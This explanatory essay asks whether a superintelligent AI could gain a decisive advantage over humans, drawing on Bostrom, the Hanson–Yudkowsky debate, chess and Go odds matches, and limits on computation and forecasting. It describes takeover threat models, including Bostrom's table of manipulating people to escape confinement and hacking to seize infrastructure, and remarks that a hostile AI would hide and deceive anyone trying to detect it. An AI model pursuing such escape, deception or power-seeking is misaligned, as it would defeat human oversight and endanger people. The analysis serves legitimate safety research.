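# Could a Superintelligent AI Gain a Decisive Advantage over Humans in Markets, Hacking and Technology?

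## What do superintelligence and decisive advantage mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans across almost all cognitive tasks. How much this would help it against humans depends on the task, as two board games show. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a careful child can learn to force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Chess has far more, and no human can expect to beat a good program at it. Many writers on the future of AI assume that a superintelligence would win at whatever it tried, including trading shares, breaking into computers, inventing weapons and persuading people.

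It is hard to say which of the two games a stock market, a computer network or a drug laboratory resembles. A trader competes with thousands of others whose knowledge has already moved the price. An intruder needs an opening that the network's defenders have left. A chemist with a brilliant idea still has to wait for tests in cells, animals and patients. The boundaries of a domain can also change. A superintelligence that kept to the rules of tic-tac-toe could only draw. But, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in *Superintelligent* (2016), one that badly wanted to beat a real person might sabotage the opponent. The contest would then involve far more than the nine squares, and there would be more headroom, meaning distance between the best human play and the best possible play.

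### Two standards for superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This excludes programs such as Deep Fritz, which only plays chess. The definition does not specify how the system works. Bostrom described three forms, which the researcher Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). A speed superintelligence thinks so fast that the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

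*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a stricter standard. A superintelligence must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish about ten times faster. If the group had 20,000 experts, the machine would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work in about one year. The experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without such a limit, the standard would rise as better tools made people more capable, and the experts could even spend the decade building a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

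Whether a superintelligence is compared with individuals or institutions matters because people usually compete in groups. A system that could outthink any individual chemist might still lose to a pharmaceutical company with laboratories, records of past failures and thousands of chemists. Anyone arguing that a superintelligence would win in some field therefore has to specify whether it would beat a person or an institution.

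Neither standard determines how much a given level of ability would achieve. Bostrom pointed out that even if someone could establish that a future AI had an IQ of, say, 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. Defining a superintelligence as something that wins everywhere, and then concluding that it would win everywhere, is circular. Yudkowsky warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that because a superintelligence has limits, they must be close to ours. A supernova's heat is also finite, but a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it.

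No AI system meets either standard in December 2026, though the best ones already do work that few or no humans could match. Genewein and colleagues cite a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force, can blow up in finite time; the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that let users gain privileges they were not granted; and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. The same systems are still clearly weak at continual learning and robust planning.

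### Better, unbeatable, dominant

A machine can be better than people at a task without being unbeatable, and it can be unbeatable in one field without controlling anything outside it. People arguing about AI often treat one of these abilities as proof of the next.

Yudkowsky calls a performer "weakly superhuman" at a task if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, "strongly superhuman" if it beats everyone by a significant margin, and "optimal" if nothing could do better. Even optimal play may bring no advantage. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a person who plays well can always force a draw. A small edge in skill may bring only a modest advantage. A program that forecast share prices slightly better than every fund manager might earn a good return without putting any of them out of business.

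A decisive advantage in a domain is a lead so large that human opponents cannot expect to win or catch up, even with the resources they actually have, including computers, money, laws, allies and often a head start. In chess, such resources are no longer enough. A reader commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) described a contest in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, working with an older program, Rybka, lost by 3.5 points to 0.5 against the newer program Stockfish 5. Rybka's rating was about 3,050 and Stockfish's 3,290, so a moderate gap between the programs was enough to defeat a strong human with a strong assistant. The defenders of a computer network have options that Naroditsky lacked, such as reconfiguring the network or disconnecting it.

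A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder could then set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. How large a lead this takes depends on the circumstances. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since the holder may have to be safe from existing and future attacks.

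The early Cold War shows that a country can have a large lead in one domain without gaining power over the world. For some years, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on AI policy, several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war. Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll, and the Soviet Union built its own bombs, bombers and missiles. People still dispute whether the monopoly could have given the United States world domination. One reader in the discussion under Grace's post thought a rapid atomic campaign might have done so. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942.

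The essay concludes that an advantage is not decisive if nobody would use it. Its definition requires both the ability and a plausible political will to stop all rivals from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Bostrom separates ability from will, which seems better for studying what intelligence can achieve, because a machine need not share Eisenhower's reluctance. Apart from the question of will, Grace argues that the world's copies of an AI could together be more capable than all of humanity and still hold no strategic advantage, because different owners might control them and they would not act as a unit.

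### Bostrom's six superpowers

To connect particular skills with power over the world, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter most to an AI seeking control.

| Superpower | The skill | What Bostrom expected it to give |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research on improving minds | Higher intelligence for the system itself, and through it the other five powers |
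| Strategising | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Success at distant goals, even against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states and organisations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Stolen computing power and money, escape, control of infrastructure and military robots |
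| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology | Military force, surveillance, settlement of space |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Wealth to spend on influence, services and hardware |

An AI has a "superpower" here only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so no two agents can hold the same superpower at once. Being the best hacker in the world would not be enough, because a hacking superpower requires outmatching every security team and intelligence agency put together. The table describes how valuable such abilities would be, but leaves open whether any machine could acquire them.

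Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, starting from a comparison with humans. Humans dominate other animals because a slightly expanded set of mental faculties lets us accumulate knowledge from one generation to the next, so an entity with much greater intelligence should be extremely powerful. He also argued that an AI could use some skills to acquire others. For example, an AI that excelled at AI research but handled people badly could build itself the social ability it lacked.

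In a review that Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected the idea that greater intelligence must bring greater power. Davis observed that brains had grown much more in size and complexity before humans appeared than they did in the step to humans, without a comparable gain in power. Perhaps a superintelligence would compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, with a far better brain but not much more power. If so, we cannot infer from human evolution alone how much power a gain in intelligence brings, and the amount may well differ between tasks such as persuading a voter and designing a drug. The next gain could still achieve a lot, because the human step may have mattered by crossing a threshold, and machines that learn from human writing start beyond it.

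### Takeoff and the debate of 2008

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called it slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He placed its end very high, at a "strong superintelligence" vastly more capable than all of present humanity combined. The speed depends on two quantities:

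rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If recalcitrance is constant and the AI does all the design work itself, effort grows in proportion to intelligence, so intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considered a case with faster growth, in which human designers applying constant effort double the system's capability every 18 months. This implies that recalcitrance falls as capability rises. Eventually the AI contributes as much to its own design as the humans do. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months from that point.

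These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves near the human level. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, growth slows instead of accelerating. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions in finite natural systems usually slow accelerating growth long before it runs away, and that nobody knows at what point they would slow AI research.

Speed matters because faster improvement widens the gap between competitors. Bostrom imagined two projects six months apart. Each needs nine months to reach the point where the AI drives its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival's AI starts driving its own improvement. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's post, doubted that a small group could exploit such a lead. A team with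 a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and he thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. Another reader objected that the team would not need to outproduce everyone if it could steal, or could gain control of something small and crucial such as the armed forces.

Much of this restates, more formally, an argument that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had on a blog in late 2008. It was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), "foom" being their word for very rapid self-improvement. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's claim that a cheap, unnoticed AI in a basement could, without warning and over perhaps a weekend, become powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually outdo people at nearly all mental tasks,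 but he did not accept that one small project would leave everyone else behind.

Hanson began with a business plan for an imaginary firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. The firm keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about where computing was going, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and did not displace any competitors. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually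 build up across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky replied that the important variable was recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design. A better computer mouse did little to improve its user's mind, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves the designer. The two largely agreed on what lets a winner pull away. Competitors stay close when information leaks, when they share standards and when they depend on other firms' inputs. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when early wins make later wins easier. These conditions vary by industry, so a lead that would be overwhelming in one might disappear within months in another.

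Events since 2008 have made it less likely that a single AI built in a basement could take over the world in a weekend. The leading AI systems come from companies that spend billions of dollars on data centres. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* estimates that the transition to strong superintelligence would take months to years under current methods, and that several projects might advance together. This evidence has less bearing on whether machines could become unbeatable in a particular field. Chess programs took decades to overtake the best grandmasters, who now have no prospect of catching up.

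## Why expect greater intelligence to win in almost every domain?

People who expect a superintelligence to win in almost every domain seldom claim to know how it would win. An amateur can be sure of losing to the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen without being able to predict any of his moves. People who hold this view think humans can likewise predict that they would lose to a superintelligence in business, war and science without knowing what methods it would use.

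### Relative efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this attitude in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine aliens with thousands of years' more science visiting the Earth and estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The estimate would be wrong, because even a superintelligence could not count the atoms exactly, but we would have no idea whether it was too high or too low. It would be silly to predict that the aliens would guess 10% too low because they had forgotten how light hydrogen is, since they could think of that as easily as we can.

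Yudkowsky and Soares call this relative efficiency. Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob in a domain if Bob cannot predict any way in which her probabilities are mistaken. She is instrumentally efficient if he cannot predict any way in which her choices fail to serve her goals. Magnus Carlsen's chess moves are efficient relative to most people, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish. The prices of heavily traded shares are close to efficient relative to nearly everyone.

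Efficiency requires a large gap in skill. Someone moderately better than you at chess will usually win, but will also make blunders that you recognise. Against an efficient player, a move that looks bad should make you doubt your own analysis.

In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, a chatbot from 2024, whether Ultron had better options, and it promptly listed many. A safety plan is therefore bad if it depends on a superintelligence overlooking something obvious to a cinema audience.

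However, being efficient does not determine how much a player gains. A perfect tic-tac-toe player is efficient relative to everyone and still only draws. The aliens' estimate may contain no error we could predict and still be far off. If Bob starts far enough ahead, he may beat Alice without ever finding a mistake in her play.

### Rich domains

Believers reply that real life offers far more options than a board game. A domain is rich, relative to our intelligence, if it contains too many strategies for us to search and we know of no rule that limits what a cleverer player could achieve. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, because we can list every game. In a real room, a player could also bribe or drug the opponent, bribe the referee, or tamper with the cameras to make the opponent seem to have cheated. Some options may depend on physical effects that nobody considered relevant. An evolutionary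 algorithm meant to make a clock circuit out of transistors once produced a radio instead, which picked up a regular signal from nearby equipment.

On this view, the world is like a very large game that humans play poorly. A contributor to *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a LessWrong forum discussion, compared us to a four-year-old playing a third game of chess who keeps forgetting half the rules. If so, even a modest gain in intelligence might be decisive.

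Almost all real domains may well be rich, but that does not mean a superintelligence would dominate them. In a rich domain we cannot rule out a winning strategy, but there might still be none, or the machine might be unable to find it or lack the means to carry it out. The weather is far too complicated for us to search, yet another contributor to the LessWrong discussion doubted that a much more intelligent forecaster could beat a meteorologist at predicting it a year ahead. Small uncertainties grow too quickly. Controlling the weather might even take fewer resources than predicting it that far ahead, in which case resources would be a limit as well as intelligence.

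People can also use options that nobody listed in advance when a domain has many possible moves. The defenders of a monetary system, unlike chess players, can change the rules during the game. Two readers in the same discussion argued about Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's wartime scheme to forge British banknotes. One took it as a sign that a ruthless enemy could easily bring down the systems that hold society together. The other replied that Britain could have issued more secure notes and used tax and bank records to restore people's fortunes.

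Richness is thus a good reason for caution. An engineer who wants to confine a superintelligence should assume there are ways out that nobody has thought of. But to forecast that the machine would win, we also need reason to think it could find and use good strategies much better than people can.

### What digital minds could do better

Some of those reasons come from differences between computers and brains. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. More hardware can speed up a single line of thought or run many in parallel. A digital mind can also have far more working memory than a person, and can move to a better computer when one becomes available.

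Operators can also copy an AI exactly, including everything it has learned. Nobody can copy an experienced surgeon, so each new one must train for years. Copies of an AI can share records of their work, and identical copies can also pool the numerical adjustments that learning makes to them. A system could get many lifetimes of simulated practice in one speciality, and its owners could then run as many copies as they needed. However, shared records have limits, because, as Genewein and colleagues note, watching another agent's decisions may not reveal which of its actions caused the results.

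The number of copies of an AI could become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on computing power 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these multiply to roughly tenfold growth a year. If that continued for a decade, an AI that can run as one copy today could run as ten billion, more than the human population. They add that stronger systems may each need much more computing power, which would reduce the number.

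Such advantages help most when people can divide a task into parts or when thinking is the slow step. Ten billion copies could, for example, inspect an enormous amount of software at once. Digital minds also have drawbacks, since analogue computation could in principle use less energy and a digital system has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world. Genewein and colleagues also cite the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that people communicate so slowly that they have to form deep, compressed models of the world and of each other, and that a machine that exchanges data quickly might never need to. Training on human writing seems to give models many of our abstractions, though perhaps not enough.

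Running more copies of an AI at higher speed might only produce a lot of human-level thinking. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, Kaj Sotala asked whether the thinking itself could be much better. Sotala drew on research suggesting that human expertise combines pattern recognition and mental simulation. Pattern recognition lets a firefighter recognize a typical garage fire at once. Mental simulation helps in unfamiliar situations, such as when the firefighter has to work out where to attach a rescue harness without injuring the person in it. Sotala argued that AI could improve on both abilities.

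The main evidence that human experts can be outperformed came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", had no special expertise in most of the questions, such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a given date, but they predicted more accurately than professional intelligence analysts who could see classified data. Tetlock measured accuracy on a scale where 0 is perfect, 0.5 is random guessing and 2 is the worst possible score. After one year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, and by the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as the others predicted events 100 days ahead. They often asked what would have to happen for the answer to be yes, and what for it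 to be no, and a machine could do this for many more possibilities.

These results show that professionals can perform well below the best achievable level. But the superforecasters were human, and a score of 0.07 leaves little room for improvement on questions of that kind. Any large advantage for a machine would have to come from harder questions, some of which may be impossible for anyone to answer. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible. Sotala accepted that prediction has limits but saw no reason to think that people are generally close to them.

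Learning also requires feedback. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, and they become good at their work. Intelligence analysts and parole officers often get little useful feedback, and long experience does not make them much better. A superintelligence would also get little feedback wherever the right answer takes a long time to become known, although it could learn more from each case than a person does.

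### How much room is there above us?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) guessed that there is a lot of headroom above human performance overall, but called this an open question and argued that the amount varies by task.

There is little headroom above human performance when we know what the best performance looks like and people already come close to it, as in solving a Rubik's cube. Headroom is also small when people already get most of the value. A superintelligence might design better forks much faster than we do, but if today's forks are 95% as good as forks can be, it cannot make them twice as good. Very hard tasks can also have little headroom, because further improvement quickly becomes intractable. Some computations grow too large for any machine, and chaotic systems such as the weather cannot be predicted far ahead.

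Grace expected much more room for improvement where people use clumsy methods. Humans can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. Grace suspects that people do much of their thinking with mental tools made for something else, and reports using intuitions about water to reason about the economy. There should also be plenty to gain on tasks where thinking takes up the time and a result is worth twice as much if it comes twice as fast. For some tasks, theory may indicate that the best possible performance is far beyond anything yet seen.

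Contests can also leave a lot of room for improvement, because the value of skill depends on the opponent's skill. Each side gains by improving for as long as the other keeps improving, except in games as simple as tic-tac-toe. But the winner of a zero-sum contest gains only what the loser loses. Grace imagined a world in which brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers and verdicts stay much the same. In that world, people soon learn to resist better advertisements, and a brief golden age of science ends once researchers have made the newly easy discoveries.

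Most occupations mix several of these tasks. A drug company has to think of promising molecules, test them in patients and compete for sales. A superintelligence might be much better than humans at thinking of molecules, only a little better at testing them and, for as long as its rivals lacked similar machines, somewhat better at competing for sales.

### Chess at odds

Chess offers a way to measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. A strong player can play a weak one "at odds", meaning the stronger player starts without some pieces. The handicap that makes the game even shows how much material the difference in skill is worth.

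A blogger who writes under the name titotal tried this against Stockfish 14 and published the results as *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which convert a difference in rating into an expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is how many points higher the opponent's rating is. titotal put their own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549, which gives titotal an expected score of about one in 1.3 million with equal pieces.

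When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding serious blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%. The exchanges also left Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

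Smaller handicaps were much harder to exploit. When Stockfish gave up two bishops, titotal won two of four games. When it gave up a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more for the first win. A rook starts in the corner and usually matters late in the game, so Stockfish had time to win material back before the missing rook mattered. When it gave up a knight, titotal lost every game. By titotal's estimate, the extra queen made an amateur perform like a player rated 3,900, while the extra rook made an amateur perform like one rated only 2,750.

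titotal concluded that some disadvantage in resources will defeat any level of intelligence. Humans might therefore beat a much smarter AI if they discovered it early, while they still controlled its electricity and the world's armies.

Readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses the moves that would work best against perfect replies, which would beat a player without a queen anyway, so it does not set the risky traps that a human would fall into. One reader on LessWrong noticed that when Stockfish is losing an endgame, it often moves its king away to delay checkmate, which makes the win easier for a player who does not know how to finish. Strong humans play differently, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura once reached a master's rating in a series of fast online games despite giving away his queen in every one.

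Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play at odds against people by training it against models that imitate human play. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explained that finding the best move matters much less at odds than creating and keeping tension, and that Leela often sacrifices even more material to get winning chances. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in a match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Nakamura later lost blitz matches to Leela by 14 to 2 at knight odds and 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the Leela odds programs on home computers.

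Thinking time makes a great difference to the human's results. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes an exhibition in which the grandmaster Awonder Liang scored one win, seven draws and six losses at knight odds. All six losses came in the fastest games, where each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move. At slower speeds, Liang won one game and drew three. Joel Benjamin then played eight slow games at the same odds and won the match with two wins, five draws and one loss.

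Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a larger test from November 2025, in which Leela gave rook odds in 31 slow games against players rated from 1,900 to 2,463. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed against up to a dozen of them at once. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. In every game a human won, Stockfish measured the human's accuracy at 97% or higher, and some players lost with 92%. Even so, Leela performed about 600 rating points below its level at rook odds in blitz against elite grandmasters.

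Kaufman estimated how strong a human must be to score 50% against Leela. The blitz figures, which a reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion, use ratings from the website Lichess. The slow-chess figures, from the Jerusalem report, use international chess federation ratings, so the two columns are on different scales.

| Leela plays without | Blitz rating for an even match (March 2025) | Slow-chess rating for an even match (December 2025) |
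|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2,550 | no estimate |
| Rook | 3,050 | about 2,400 |
| Knight | 3,200 | about 2,600 |

Carlsen's blitz rating on Lichess was 3,131 at the time, so even he would have been expected to lose at knight odds. titotal, with a blitz rating of about 1,200 on the same site, would have had little hope at queen odds. The general conclusion that enough material beats any skill still holds, but the amount needed turned out to be far larger than titotal's games suggested. Those games were against a program that plays badly from behind, so they were a poor guide to how much material a player needs against one that plays well from behind.

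Chess engines have continued to improve. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes a prize for the first titled player to come out ahead against Leela in blitz when it gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters and many international masters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won 20 to 14. He lost more games than he won on the first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and Kaufman expected its results to get noticeably worse with each extra minute on the clock.

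Humans can still beat a superhuman chess program if its handicap is large enough. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess reported beating Leela, after about nine attempts, when it started without both bishops and both knights. The commenter thought that a superhuman search achieves much more when there are many moves to search. With only a queen, two rooks and some pawns, Leela had few options, and a beginner could check them one at a time. According to the post, online results probably overstate the program's strength, because people who start winning regularly stop playing or choose a harder game.

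Extra pieces help weak chess players less than strong ones, because weak players soon lose them again. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, put the value of a knight at about 1,000 rating points for an international master, about 600 for a decent club player and perhaps 50 for a typical eight-year-old. If something similar holds outside chess, the value of humanity's advantage in resources would depend on how well we could use them.

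### Go, and the weaknesses of superhuman programs

Go allows finer handicaps than chess. The weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the game begins, and adding one stone changes the game less than removing a chess piece. Before computers mastered Go, professionals liked to guess how many stones they would need against a perfect player. A contributor to the forum thread *Code Name* (2026) recalled a remark, possibly by Go Seigen, a great twentieth-century player, that against God he would be uncertain of the result with two stones and quite sure of winning with three.

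In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, took a two-stone handicap against the program KataGo, lost the first game and won the next two. The handicap put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with a 99% chance of winning, and he won by 11.5 points, according to a Hong Kong report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). He also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. The Chinese program FineArt wins about 90% of casual games in which it gives professionals two stones and they play with a minute a move, a guest told the game designer Frank Lantz in *Go Lives*.

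Shin won the second game by playing a long opening sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. A Guangzhou newspaper report on that game, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), explained that when such a program starts a fight or leaves a group of stones in apparent danger, a human has to assume that it has an answer ready. The best hope is therefore to avoid fighting and protect the initial lead. In other words, top professionals treat KataGo as efficient relative to themselves.

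Trust that the stronger player will win can be misplaced. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to defeat KataGo and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. Their programs did not play Go well. The best-known method is to let KataGo's stones form a ring and then surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. The method also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned it and consistently won without a computer's help.

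KataGo was far better than any human in ordinary play, yet people could predict exactly how it would go wrong. Superhuman results, even over thousands of games, therefore do not establish that a system is efficient relative to humans, meaning that humans cannot predict its mistakes.

Defences have only partly helped. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried training KataGo on hand-made examples of the trap, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of its neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the ring. Go should be one of the easier places to fix such a problem, because its rules are simple and programs learn it by playing against opponents.

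A superintelligence might have similar blind spots, but they might be much harder to find. Wang and colleagues could train against KataGo for as long as they liked, and KataGo did not change its play after losing. A machine that learned from its first defeat, or that allowed no practice games, would give opponents far less opportunity to find and exploit its weaknesses.

### What games leave out

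Chess players take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still has to wait for the reply. Outside games, as a reader on LessWrong pointed out, it could make a thousand moves in the meantime. Readers also noted that a clever but weak party would normally hide, look for allies and gather resources before fighting openly. titotal's hopeful case depends on people discovering a hostile AI early, but one critic answered that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence.

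Other differences favour humans. A chess program never has to persuade anyone to keep its computer running, whereas an AI would at first depend on people for electricity and repairs. titotal also observed that an AI would struggle to use its intelligence to stop a missile heading for its servers. Practice matters for both sides, but a struggle for control of the world might happen only once. Leela learned from a vast number of games, and titotal needed about 50 games to win once at rook odds.

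Both chess players can also see the whole board, whereas real opponents keep secrets, which titotal expected to favour the more intelligent side. But secrecy can also protect the less intelligent side, because a mind can reason only from the information it has. Even unlimited calculation from public data may not be enough to locate every nuclear submarine, and some of what a planner would most like to know, such as what people will decide next year, does not exist yet.

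## What can no intelligence predict or compute?

Some limits would apply to any mind, however intelligent. No signal travels faster than light, and no mind can predict how a fair coin will land next week. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect a superintelligence to be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they sort its limits into six kinds.

| Kind of limit | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
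| Physics | Signals have a top speed, and computing takes energy and space | A computer split between London and New York must wait at least 37 milliseconds for one half to answer the other |
| Real time | Processes that nobody can simulate accurately take as long as they take | The effects of a diet over 20 years |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible to build, and the rest take time and materials | Building a power station |
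| Ignorance | Measurements are incomplete and never perfectly precise | Next month's weather |
| Complexity | Some problems need far too many steps once they grow large | Perfect play on ever larger chessboards |
| Logic | For some questions, no method always gives the right answer | Whether any given program will ever stop |

These limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing. Genewein and colleagues point out that we cannot tell from the list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate an entire human brain or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state.

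Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but today's computers use far more than that minimum, so they could become far more efficient before reaching it. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that limit, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would be enough to erase more than 10²⁰ bits.

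Logic sets some absolute limits on what can be computed, but they seldom matter in practice. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first on a copy of the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, making the prediction wrong. Engineers still routinely prove that particular programs stop.

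A similar trick works against forecasters. Nobody can correctly announce what a person will do if that person hears the announcement and is determined to do something else. A forecaster could still be right if the prediction were kept secret.

### Chaos and the forecasting horizon

A system is chaotic if small errors in our knowledge of its present state grow exponentially as we predict further ahead. The weather is the standard example. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a certain size. Better measurements reduce the error at the start, so it takes longer to reach that size:

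extra days of forecast = 2 × log₂(improvement in measurement)

Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely lets the error double about ten more times, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and so extends the forecast by about 20 days. Extending it by 40 days would require measurements a million times more precise, and extending it by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise. A superintelligence could design better instruments and make better use of their data, but it could not reduce the precision needed for each extension by thinking more.

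The real atmosphere is harder to predict than the example because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in whole storm systems, and then spread to larger scales. Very precise measurements therefore extend forecasts by less than the formula suggests. After about ten days, detailed simulations have typically been no more useful than a place's historical averages. AI models trained on past weather must also start from imperfect measurements.

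Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, thinks that prediction in general has a horizon beyond which uncertainty dominates and more computing power no longer helps. Human history may have such a horizon too. Kahneman and Klein imagined that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. To predict the century's actual course, a forecaster in 1880 would have needed to predict facts about individual cells.

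The averages of a chaotic system are often predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Madrid on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be drier there than November. A superintelligence might find many such regularities that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages also drift unpredictably. Single neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions, but researchers do not know how unpredictable this makes a whole person's behaviour.

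Chance also limits how well a perfect forecaster could score. On Tetlock's scale, where 0 is perfect and random guessing earns 0.5, the average score on a yes-or-no question is

average score = 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

Here p is the chance of the event given the available information, and q is the forecast. Suppose p is 70%. A superintelligence that forecasts exactly 70% will average 0.42, while a person who forecasts 60% will average 0.44. Better reasoning can remove only the second term, which is 0.02 in this example. To do much better, the machine would have to obtain information that the person lacks.

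Prediction can be hard even with perfect information. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn what happens after a million steps is to work through all million. Some very simple systems seem to be irreducible, including rows of black and white squares that change colour according to their neighbours. A fast computer can still predict a slow process by simulating it faster than it happens. But if an economy were irreducible, predicting it exactly might take a simulation about as complicated as the economy itself, though a rough forecast might take much less computation.

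### Questions that more data cannot answer

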